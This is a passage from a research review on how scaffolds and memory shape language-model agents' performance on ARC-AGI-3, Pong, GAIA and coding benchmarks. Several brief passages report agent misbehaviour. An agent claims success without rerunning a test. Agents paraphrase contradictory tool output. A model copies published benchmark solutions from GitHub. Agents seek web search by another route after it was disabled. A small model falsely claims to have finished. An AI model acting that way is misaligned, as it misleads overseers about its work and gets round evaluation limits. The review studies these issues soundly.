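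A planner then uses the program to search for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches the inferred goal. The agent carries out the sequence in the real game, one action at a time, and stops as soon as a grid differs from the program's prediction. If the planner finds no route, the network picks something to investigate, such as an unexplained object, and the planner looks for a way to reach it. Only real moves count towards the score, so the agent can run its program any number of times.

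The files carry over from one level to the next. The scaffold also saves every past version, so the agent can look up rules it has tried and discarded. In one game, the network wrote eleven versions of the rulebook. Before its first move, it listed two competing ideas about how some symbols were oriented, and evidence from later levels led it to reverse a rule about the cursor.

Zhao and colleagues describe this loop as a route to recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the parts it uses to improve itself. In Memento 3, those parts are the rulebook and the program.

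### Results on the public games

Memento 3 cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 100.0. For each level, the scoring formula divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed, and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 0.25. The formula caps each level at 1.15 and each game at 100, so an agent gains nothing by using fewer than about 93% of the human's actions on a level. The score therefore doesn't fully reflect Memento 3's efficiency, as it used 7,518 actions, 44% of the human total of 17,135.

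Claude Opus 5 scored 59.3 points lower in ARC Prize's Standard harness. That run used high reasoning effort instead of extra-high, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

Public games are also weaker evidence than hidden ones. ARC Prize released the public games as an easier demonstration set and reserves the hidden games for testing whether agents generalise. Anyone can study the public games while designing a scaffold, and a network trained after their release may have had material about them in its training data. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, raises this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. Both that model and Claude Opus 5 are newer than the games. Zhao and colleagues accept that clearing the public set can't isolate what their design contributes.

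Other designs reach the same maximum score. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the agent decide whether to have a program built. With Claude Opus 5, the agent scored 100.00 using only 6,641 actions.

Rodionov tested whether an agent needs to keep its world model as a program by comparing four versions of one coding agent. The simplest was required to keep only a written description of the game, although it could still write short programs. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, this version cleared every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. With the older GPT-5.5, it scored higher than a version that also had to maintain a program. A version that added simplification and exact replay came first in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. A strong network can evidently do without a permanent program on these games, although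 checking one against the record seems to help.

Zhao and colleagues ran the opposite test by removing the rulebook and keeping the program. They chose an easy, a medium and a hard game, and Memento 3 scored 100 on all three with or without the rulebook.

| Game | Actions with rulebook | Actions without | Agent turns with rulebook | Agent turns without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 (easy) | 75 | 79 | 132 | 174 |
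| ka59 (medium) | 341 | 382 | 298 | 310 |
| cn04 (hard) | 201 | 216 | 248 | 346 |

The rulebook reduced actions by 9% and turns by 18%. These figures come from single runs on three games, and a difference of four actions could easily be chance. Removing the rulebook also left most of the agent's knowledge in place, because the program still contained the rules that the network had worked out, so the test measures the benefit of having the rules in English as well as in code.

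### A wall or column 7

Suppose every wall the agent has seen is at column 7. Zhao and colleagues point out that two rules then fit the record equally well, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7". Programs based on either rule reproduce every recorded frame, so both pass the replay check. If the next level has a wall at column 12, the first program predicts a pushed box will stop there, and the second predicts it will stop in the open at column 7.

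This is an example of underdetermination, in which more than one explanation fits the evidence. The number of explanations that fit can grow quickly with the number of unobserved cases. Suppose a game has ten kinds of contact between objects and the record covers seven of them. If each of the other three has two plausible outcomes, eight different programs fit the record.

More data doesn't help unless the rival programs disagree about it. Every program that passes exact replay predicted the recorded observations with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between any two survivors where they started:

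p(θ | H) / p(θ′ | H) = p(θ) / p(θ′)

If the wall rule was 32 times as probable as the column rule before the game, it is still 32 times as probable after a thousand moves that both rules explain. Pushing one box towards a wall at column 12 would decide between the two rules.

The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how probable each one was beforehand. Zhao and colleagues suggest that shorter explanations should start out more probable, with each extra bit of length halving the probability. The agent doesn't calculate these lengths, but relies on the network to prefer simpler rules and code. Length would be little help here because the two English sentences are almost equally long, and code that compares a column number with 7 may be shorter than code that checks for a wall. A network that chooses the wall rule is probably drawing on what it learned in training about boxes and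 walls.

The weights contribute to the world model even when every rule is in a file. The network writes the rulebook and the program from the record and its own weights, so the two files contain no evidence about this particular game that the record lacks. When they correctly predict a situation the agent has never met, the network has supplemented the record with general knowledge of how such games work, unless the guess was lucky.

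That knowledge can also mislead agents. Rodionov describes an ARC Prize analysis of 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents applied an unsuitable idea from a familiar game, and others noticed an action's local effect but inferred the wrong general rule from it.

A wrong rule can also keep an agent from finding the evidence against it. An agent that has adopted the column rule won't plan a route that needs a box to go past column 7, so it may never make the push that would refute the rule. Zhao and colleagues show that a wrong program can persist indefinitely if it makes mistakes only in situations that plans made with it never reach.

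One way to catch errors in a written world model is to keep several pairs of rulebook and program at once. Each pair must reproduce all of a single shared record. When the pairs' plans differ, the agent follows one at random, which makes it more likely to discover an error in one model while following another.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on wa30, the game that took the human players the most actions. The agent needed 597 actions with two models and 899 with one. Two of the nine levels account for about 70% of the saving. Each version was run only once, and the single-model run may have been unlucky, since baseline1 also kept one model and finished the game in 645 actions. The result fits their argument but is only weak evidence for it.

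### Playing Pong without the network

In ARC-AGI-3, the network remains available throughout the game. Zhao and colleagues also had their agent learn the Atari game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth. In Pong, the network ran only before the evaluation.

The agent again built a rulebook and a program from its own play. Its first rule was that the angle of a bounce depended on which of four bands of the paddle the ball hit, and no band returned the ball horizontally. A hit near the centre then sent the ball straight back, and the network replaced the rule with a formula that allowed this. Further hits showed that the formula overestimated the ball's vertical speed, so the network revised the rule again.

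The finished controller estimates the ball's speed and the opponent's movements from recent frames, uses the program to predict the result of each possible action, and picks one. It doesn't call the network. After learning from 9,504 frames of play, the controller won all three evaluation games 21–0, each with a different opening. When Claude Opus 5 chose every move itself, from the two latest observations and with no memory, it lost by 19 points.

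EfficientZero, which trains neural networks to model and play such games, averaged 20.1 points after 400,000 frames. The comparison favours Memento 3 because EfficientZero starts with untrained networks, whereas Claude Opus 5 had very probably read about Pong in training. The 9,504 frames are what the agent needed in addition to that knowledge.

An agent can also play Pong well with an imperfect model. The program never passed an exact replay of full frames, and some errors in drawing the screen and moving the paddles remained. Zhao and colleagues note that the model only has to be accurate enough for the decisions that matter to the controller. In a deterministic game, a program that makes definite predictions has an error of 1 wherever it is wrong, so a single mistake would make the error bound that Richens and colleagues use uninformative. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee a model here,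 because winning at Pong is a single goal.

During those three games, the policy was a program. Deleting the network's weights then would not have affected play, although the program would not have existed without them.

### Programs written from the same evidence

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, combine written hypotheses, code and statistics. Claude Opus 4.8 writes both an English account of the game and a Python program. The developers supply the control loop, a replay checker and a system that counts what has happened each time the agent tried a certain action on a certain type of object. From these counts, the scaffold gives each combination a priority for further testing:

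priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of trials)

An untested combination has a priority of 1. The priority falls to 0.5 after one trial and to 0.14 after six trials with the same outcome. If the six trials split evenly between two outcomes, it is 0.57. In a deterministic game, mixed outcomes mean the agent has overlooked a relevant difference between the cases. In ft09, for example, clicking a square changes its colour, and in later levels some clicks also change nearby squares. The network then has to identify which squares have this effect.

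The full system scored 78.4 on the public games and cleared 20 of them. Without the statistics, the same network scored 58.2 and cleared 12, often because it never discovered a mechanism it needed, such as a button. The counts contain only information already in the record, but they help the agent choose better experiments and so end up with a better record.

Courtis and colleagues then gave the network the same record of moves each time but told it to organise its program in different ways. The version that had to attach every rule to a type of object predicted unseen transitions worst. Programs that kept objects separate but allowed shared rules for their interactions did best. Because the record and the weights stayed the same, the differences in generalisation came from the instructions alone. The experiment used one demanding game, g50t, and variations on it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all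 the programs, so the result shows that the scaffold influences the choice among possible models, but testing the influence of the weights would require giving one record to two different networks.

In another comparison, the agent had no permanent English account of the game, and it needed more actions and more rounds of rewriting early on, when it had tested few of the objects. The written account had kept a record of rejected explanations and unanswered questions, so the network did not have to work out again why it had adopted a rule. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that even with the account, passing the replay check does not guarantee that the world model is correct about objects the agent has never touched.

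### Starting from written rules

The network has less to discover when its input includes the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an English description of a board or card game and recordings of five games. From these, the network wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, update the state and detect the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program with the recordings and returned any errors to the network for correction. A standard planner, Monte Carlo tree search, then used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

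The tests covered ten games, including four invented for the study so that the network could not have learned them in training. In the five games without hidden information, the programs were accurate, and the planner played about as well with them as with the games' real code. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. The network had received the same rules and recordings in both cases, so the improvement came from turning them into code and searching with it.

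Gin rummy's rules were the exception. After 500 calls to the network, the program predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's multi-stage scoring. The prompt included the rules, so the difficulty was in writing them as a correct program.

In card games, the recordings sometimes omitted the hidden cards and the other players' private actions. The network then had to write a function that guessed the hidden history, and the tests could check only whether the guesses agreed with what a player had seen. For a bargaining game, the functions passed every test based on the recordings but only 67% of the tests on new games. Even with the rules available in English, the recordings were not enough to determine the correct function.

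A high score on new transitions can also hide a serious error. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) builds on this method and argues that accuracy on randomly played games doesn't show that a model is good enough to play with. Suppose a capture rule applies in one in a thousand random moves. A program without that rule still predicts 99.9% of those moves correctly, but an opponent who is trying to win may use the rule in every game.

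Lehmann and colleagues found a similar gap in ARC-AGI-3, using Claude Opus 4.8. In one version of Tycho, the scaffold automatically repaired the program whenever the program failed a check. In another, the agent chose when to ask for a program or a repair. With automatic repair, the programs reproduced the recorded moves much more accurately, but the agent scored 83.07, compared with 88.49 when it could choose. Each score comes from one run of the 25 games. Even a program that reproduces every recorded move may contain the wrong goal, or the agent may consult it at the wrong time.

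### Keeping the model as separate components

Memento 3 keeps its model in two files because Zhao and colleagues designed it for games. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a more elaborate arrangement for language-model agents in general. It uses "world model" to mean everything an agent tracks about its task, surroundings, tools and itself, and divides this into seven components.

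| Component | Proposed explicit form |
|---|---|
| Facts about the world | A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things |
| Effects and reliability of tools | A formal planning language |
| How the environment responds | A state machine or a learned model of its dynamics |
| The agent's own abilities and limits | A register of capabilities |
| Users and other agents | An explicit model of each |
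| The task | A maintained statement of the goal |
| Causes and effects | A causal graph |

At each step, the agent would load the relevant parts into a working copy, act, revise the copy based on the result and write it back. It has to be able to delete earlier conclusions as well as add new ones. Upreti and colleagues observe that current agents often revise badly. For instance, when a tool returns something that contradicts the earlier context, an agent may paraphrase the result until it seems to agree.

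In their example, a coding agent changes one comparison in a program from "less than" to "less than or equal to". A later edit accidentally restores the original, and the agent reports success without rerunning the test. A reliable record of its edits would have made the mistake easier to catch, and Memento 3's saved versions provide such a record.

Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with explicit models will do better than agents without them on measures such as consistency over time and recovery from failure, even when both complete the same number of tasks. They report no experiment, and they accept that an agent built entirely from neural networks could in principle do as well. Rodionov's results suggest that the format needs testing in each case, since a formal program was not always better than a description in English.

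The four designs also divide the writing differently between developers and the network.

| Design | Who writes the model | What the network still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Memento 3 | The network. Developers supply the loop and the replay check. | The objects, rules and goal, a preference among rules that fit equally well, and a judgement that the code matches the rulebook |
| OPINE-World | The network. Developers also supply the counts that guide exploration. | The types of object, the rules and goal, and explanations for mixed outcomes |
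| Code world models | Both. Developers provide the rules in English, and the network turns them into code. | A correct translation, and guesses about hidden cards |
| Seven components | Left open. Developers would choose the formats, and the network could update the contents. | Candidate actions for other software to check |

Writing a fact such as the capital of France into a knowledge graph leaves the original in the network's weights, although Upreti and colleagues describe their proposal as moving components out of the weights. If someone corrects the graph, the weights still contain the old fact, and the agent improves only if it follows the graph when the two disagree. A rule that the agent discovers during play, such as which way a badge turns, may never have been in the weights.

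## How much does competence change when the same weights get a different scaffold?

Claude Opus 5 scored far higher in Memento 3 than in ARC Prize's Standard harness, although the two runs weren't closely matched. Other researchers have run one network in several scaffolds under tighter controls and often found large gaps. These gaps are good evidence that competence is a property of the network and its scaffold together, but much weaker evidence about which of the two holds the knowledge of the environment.

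### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

An agent's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs for each level compared with a human baseline. To set that baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

Lehmann and Vahdati give the full scoring formula in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). Each level's weight equals its number, and a level earns nothing if the agent needs more than five times the baseline. An agent that clears the first three levels of a six-level game at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%.

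ARC Prize tested Astra on its Semi-Private games, which are separate from the public set, in two setups. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
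| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row. The adapter's 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

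An agent could score about 62.7% by clearing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline but never finishing levels that carry 37% of the weight. ARC Prize reports that once frontier models understand a level, they generally complete it with about as many actions as people do, so unfinished levels probably explain most of Astra's shortfall.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The article makes a similar mistake when it reports that Nvidia's harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, because the 30.2% comes from the Semi-Private games and the later result from the public games.

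### What Astra wrote down and what the adapter kept

In the Standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand. In a game where the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the current lengths and rotations. ARC Prize calls these notes "compact symbolic world models", but it gives no error rate for predictions made from them, so the description doesn't establish a small ε in the sense used by Richens and colleagues.

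These notes come from the harness in which Astra did worse, so it could evidently write down a game's rules and still lose more than a third of the available points.

The adapter has no built-in rules for any game. Both harnesses gave Astra the same games, and the adapter preserved only Astra's own reasoning and the record of its play. Any rule the adapter preserved between turns was therefore one the network had worked out.

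The adapter added 61.5 points even in the row with no reasoning effort, which is puzzling because there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the conversation. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low effort. A network that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, but that is only a guess.

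### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It traced Sol's low scores to two features of the official harness, one of which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Almost all of that text is grids of 4,096 cells each, so at one character per cell the harness could hold about 42 grids. The human baseline for the public games averages about 685 actions per game, so an agent that took as many actions would lose most of its record before the end.

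OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which a summary takes the place of older messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Its headline figures combine the two changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI stands to benefit from this result and ends by recommending its own programming interface. But it gives a good reason to expect the effect. It trains its networks to work with their earlier private reasoning in view, so the official harness put Sol in conditions unlike its training. ARC Prize kept the harness simple to make the networks' weaknesses easier to see and the comparisons fairer. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

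### Three ways a scaffold can raise a score

A scaffold can supply facts about the environment that the network didn't have. It can store facts that the network worked out earlier. It can also remove a handicap, such as a short time limit or a tendency to stop too early, that kept the network from using its abilities. To tell which has happened, we can check whether the scaffold contains information specific to the environment and, if so, where that information came from.

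Suppose an agent in the maze game scores 40 because it keeps walking into patrols, and any one of three changes to its scaffold would raise the score to 90: typing "patrols move two cells" into the prompt, saving the network's own note of that rule from one turn to the next, or lifting a limit that was cutting off its planning halfway through. The gain is 50 points in each case, but the scaffold supplies the rule only in the first.

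The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, gives a clear example of a scaffold supplying facts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports that a frontier model copied published solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Internet access had supplied the answers to many of the other 114, or at least made up for something the model could not do alone.

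Astra did better in the adapter mostly because the adapter kept what the network had worked out. If Astra, like Sol, was trained to see its earlier reasoning, part of the gain came from restoring that condition. But a rule that Astra worked out wasn't necessarily in its weights beforehand, and the same is true of the rules that Memento 3 wrote.

### Supplying a procedure without supplying rules

At maximum effort on the same 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 in the official harness, 38.3 with OpenAI's two settings, 89.6 in a general-purpose coding agent, 97.9 in an agent organised for ARC-AGI-3, and 100 in Tycho. Different teams produced these figures, and their agents differed in tools, inputs and spending.

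The scores of 89.6 and 97.9 come from *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026). In September and October 2026, Rodionov compared four agents, all built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex with a shell and a file system. All four received general information about levels, attempts and when to reset, but not the rules of any game.

The baseline agent was instructed to keep working until it had finished. A second version differed by one instruction, which was to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. A script answered each report only with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue. In the third version, a script also restarted the level after each failed attempt, so the network no longer decided when to reset. The fourth version, an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, also organised its records by level and attempt and had to maintain a written description of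 the game.

| Agent | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.6 | 50.5 | 70.8 | 89.6 |
| Stop and report | 34.9 | 52.4 | 77.3 | 91.0 |
| Stop and report, scripted resets | 45.9 | 61.4 | 84.6 | 93.3 |
| Designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2 | 71.1 | 92.2 | 97.9 |

The gain from scripted resets is the easiest to interpret. The network's input already included advice to reset after a failure and generally not before. A script that applied this advice reliably recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one. The script contained no information about any particular game, so the gain came from removing a handicap. The specialised agent also made the network keep a description of what it had discovered, so part of its advantage probably came from preserving those findings.

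Extra computation is a serious confound. In every column, the agents that scored higher also used more tokens. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent used nearly seven times as much inference as the baseline, by a measure that weights tokens roughly by price. With Sol at maximum effort, it used 72% more. Rodionov notes that better performance could also cause the higher token use, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to do.

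Rodionov also tested the agents on labyrinths whose hidden maps they had to explore. In some runs, they first played seven tutorial labyrinths with the whole map visible. The tutorials gave the network relevant facts and practice, but they lowered the scores of the GPT-5.5 agents at both effort settings. The stop-and-report agent's score fell from 66.7 to 58.2 at extra-high effort. With Sol at the same setting, the tutorials raised the same agent's score from 63.3 to 65.7, so facts in the context apparently help only if the network can use them.

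The instruction to stop and report improved the labyrinth scores in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, it changed the results by −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no consistent direction.

Rodionov's checks also showed that the agents could still reach web search by another route after he had disabled it. They tried this in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and he discarded every group of runs in which it happened.

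### A general assistant under three scaffolds

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that typically require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five networks on it under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One was ReAct, a standard loop that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that checked progress. The third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

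On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct. That 28-point gap is the largest in the study, but it depends on how Starace treated a software fault. A web tool sometimes returned an error code that the evaluation software couldn't read, which ended the attempt. The fault affected only the Anthropic networks, and mostly the two scaffolds that planned ahead. The table shows the gap between each network's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, in percentage points.

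| Network | Failed attempts counted as wrong | Attempts hit by the fault removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Counting the failed attempts as wrong lowers a scaffold's score for a fault unrelated to its design. Removing them could inflate the score, because the fault may have occurred mostly on questions that required a lot of web reading. The true gap for Opus could be anywhere between 14 and 28 points.

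The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser that kept its state between steps, whereas the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning scaffolds had nearly the same advantage over ReAct for Opus (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds). They organised the work quite differently but had the same tools, so much of the gap could be due to the tools. If so, ReAct's browser may have held it back, or better search results may have given the other two more facts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

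Starace had predicted that more capable networks would depend less on their scaffolds. After he removed the attempts hit by the fault, his prediction held among the Claude networks on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was large for all three and slightly larger for Opus than for Haiku.

### Coding agents and small networks

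Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat an agent's performance as a property of the model and its harness together. Much of the early evidence came from coding. They cite SWE-agent, which raised a fixed model's software repair scores by redesigning the commands it used to view and edit files. Starace cites a 2025 analysis by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little scaffolding effort and 62.2% with much more.

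Newer results on coding show smaller gaps. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the 642 tasks of their revised benchmark, with no network access except the connection to the model. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offered only a command line and stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, added tools for reading, searching and editing files, and had no such time limit.

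| Network | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the network 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold figure may understate how much scaffolds matter in general, because the networks solved about 94% of the tasks on average and had little room to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent (2.6 million) as with Pi (1.3 million).

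The researchers ran each combination once per task, so gaps of a point or two could be chance. Pi and OpenCode also installed a different version of Node from the grader's, which caused 13 runs to fail. Every scaffold gave the network the same repository and instructions, and none supplied knowledge about the software, so the remaining differences probably reflect ways the scaffolds hindered the network.

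A scaffold can severely handicap a small model. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on multi-step tasks that had to produce a usable file. The model scored 0.821 out of 1 in their own harness and 0.271 in the best of three other open harnesses.

In those three harnesses, the network usually stopped early. Of its 54 runs, 53 ended within two minutes, although it had at least ninety, and 31 scored zero. Wang and Huang argue that a larger network makes up by itself for what was missing here, such as a way to detect a false claim to have finished. Their harness runs checks on the files and rejects such a claim if the checks fail.

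Wang and Huang then switched off five of the six interventions that their harness, Mingbird, makes when the network claims to have finished, and the score on 18 new tasks fell by 0.152. Putting the same instruction in the task text didn't close the gap, which suggests the network needed software to enforce the check. Mingbird was designed for networks of this size, so the comparison with general-purpose harnesses favours it. The test with the checks switched off is better evidence, because it changes only part of one harness.

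### Scaffolds that networks write for themselves

If a scaffold can make so much difference, a capable network might write a good one for itself. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this on ARC-AGI-3 with nine combinations of network and reasoning effort. Each network wrote a complete harness three times from a minimal starting point, which gave 27 lineages. After seeing its results on five development games, the network revised the harness, then revised it again. Every version also played the other 20 public games, whose results the network never saw.

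The first versions of the harnesses averaged 24.5 on the 20 held-out games and ranged from 0 to 97.1. Astra had the best one, and its final harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Two revisions raised the held-out average by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), while scores on the five development games rose by 8.4. Some changes may have helped only on the development games. If so, the revised harnesses contained something specific to those games, which is a mild form of supplying facts.

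Scores sometimes varied widely for the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort wrote three harnesses that initially scored 20.4, 27.9 and 30.2. After two revisions they scored 53.6, 12.7 and 19.5. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain a spread that wide. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran the best harness ten times, its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4. They also re-ran the first and last versions of that harness and of the one that dropped to 12.7, three times each, and both the large gain and the large loss recurred.

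One lineage of Sol at extra-high effort repeated the design that had hurt Sol in the official harness. Its first version linked each call to the previous one and condensed the history. The network replaced this with independent calls that shared only a short notebook and the latest result. After two revisions, the score had fallen from 44.0 to 22.0 and the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18. Several parts of the harness changed together, so lost reasoning may not fully explain the lower score.

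Harnesses that people helped to design did much better than those the networks wrote for themselves. With Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, Tycho scored 100 on every public game, while the networks' final harnesses averaged 40.0 on the 20 held-out ones. Tycho's developers had used all the public games to choose between versions. Tycho also made about 600 calls to the network per game, compared with about 18 in the self-written harnesses, and kept the full record of each game available. Higher spending alone can't explain the gap, because Retrodict, another system designed with human guidance, scored 99.9 with Sol for about $26 per game. Two of Sol's own initial harnesses cost more and scored about 44.

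A poor score for a self-written harness could mean that the network writes bad software, plays badly, or both. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore let some networks play in harnesses that others had written. In Sol's harnesses, its smaller relatives Terra and Luna scored 19 to 26 points less than Sol did and only 1 to 6 points more than in their own, so they were limited mainly by their play. Sonnet 5's harnesses, by contrast, limited even Sol, which scored only 1 to 2 points more than Sonnet did in them and about 25 points less than in its own.

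Sol averaged about 2 points in the final versions of Sonnet's harnesses, but the same network scored 100 in Tycho at a higher effort setting. Its low average therefore doesn't show that its weights lack the ability to learn these games. The weights also needn't have contained the games' rules before play began, since Sol could have learned them while playing in Tycho.

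## How can the part held in the weights be measured?

The scaffold can raise or lower an agent's score, so the score alone doesn't show what the network's weights hold. To find that out, a researcher has to change one part of the system, keep the rest fixed and observe the effect. There are five main ways to do this, and each can mislead.

### Remove a component

The simplest test is to delete the notes, tools or database and run the agent again. If it does worse, it depended on the deleted part.

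Khan and Lipizzi ran such a test with four GPT-5-class networks on a six-turn task about a trip. The scaffold showed the network only a limited window of the conversation, and the agent later had to recall five facts. The agents recalled none without a memory store and averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 with one, depending on the network. The facts they missed were still in the store. The averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0 once the scaffold blocked duplicate saves, which had crowded other facts out of the agent's view.

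The facts belonged to one conversation, so the weights could hardly have supplied them. But agents without a store also recalled all five facts when instructed to restate them in every reply, which kept them in the context. So the drop to zero shows that nothing else in that particular setup could replace the store.

A removal test that finds no difference is harder to interpret. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 recorded attempts at the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three memory systems in four configurations. Success rates with memory were within 0.4 percentage points of those without it. Repeated runs without memory varied by more than that, so success rates alone showed no detectable effect of memory.

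Xu and colleagues then had a language-model judge assess from the recordings how the agent used each entry the memory system delivered. Most entries were irrelevant, and agents did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. When agents did act on an entry, it helped far more often than it misled them. But 23.2% of the attempts in which memory helped still failed, and 5 of the 16 attempts in which it did harm succeeded. The recordings don't show what the agent would have done without an entry, so these figures describe how agents used the entries but don't prove what effect the entries had.

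An agent may also never open its memory. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, although it had four relevant notes in its store, working tools for reading them and instructions that mentioned them. When the scaffold put the notes directly into the context, agents used them, and one looked up all three of the listed entries within seconds. Deleting the unopened store would not have changed the first agent's behavior, even though the notes were relevant.

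### Give the same memory to another network

A researcher can also keep the files and change the network that reads them. If a second network does well with the first one's notes and badly without them, the notes probably hold the information it lacked. If only the original network can use the notes, their meaning depends partly on that network's weights, as in the example of the cipher and its key.

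*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes a controlled version of this test. One model writes the memory and a newer model reads it, while the researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the pair of models or the software that searches the memory. The memory's format also matters, because written notes can omit evidence that a raw history would keep.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) ran such swaps with coding agents. Memories written by GPT-5-mini helped the weaker Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2, and theirs helped GPT-5-mini. On average, every combination beat having no memory, but agents did best with their own memories. *MemCollab* (2026), which tested mathematical reasoning and code generation, found that directly giving one network's memory to another can make the second perform worse. The paper suggests that the memories mix reusable knowledge with the habits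 of the network that wrote them.

One network can often use another's notes, though usually with some loss. This is limited evidence about where a world model sits, because notes can help without containing much of one. *Memory Transfer Learning* attributes its gains mainly to general knowledge about coding and the test environment. A reminder to run the tests before finishing, for instance, contains almost nothing about how a particular program behaves. A note can also help by prompting the second network to use something already in its weights.

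If a new network does badly with old notes, it may be misreading them, or it may just be weaker. To tell which, the researcher should also run the new network with no notes and with notes it wrote from the same experience.

### Edit one remembered rule

Suppose the notes in the maze game state that patrols move two cells per turn. A researcher changes "two" to "three", leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the agent now plans for three. This tests whether the agent acts on the content of its memory rather than merely benefiting from having a memory.

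Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, made many such changes across 13 networks and nine environments. The agents' memory held full records of earlier successes and short lessons drawn from earlier attempts. When the researchers emptied the records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks, performance usually fell sharply. When they corrupted the lessons, or even replaced them with strings of symbols such as "%$#&", performance often hardly changed. Larger networks did better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons.

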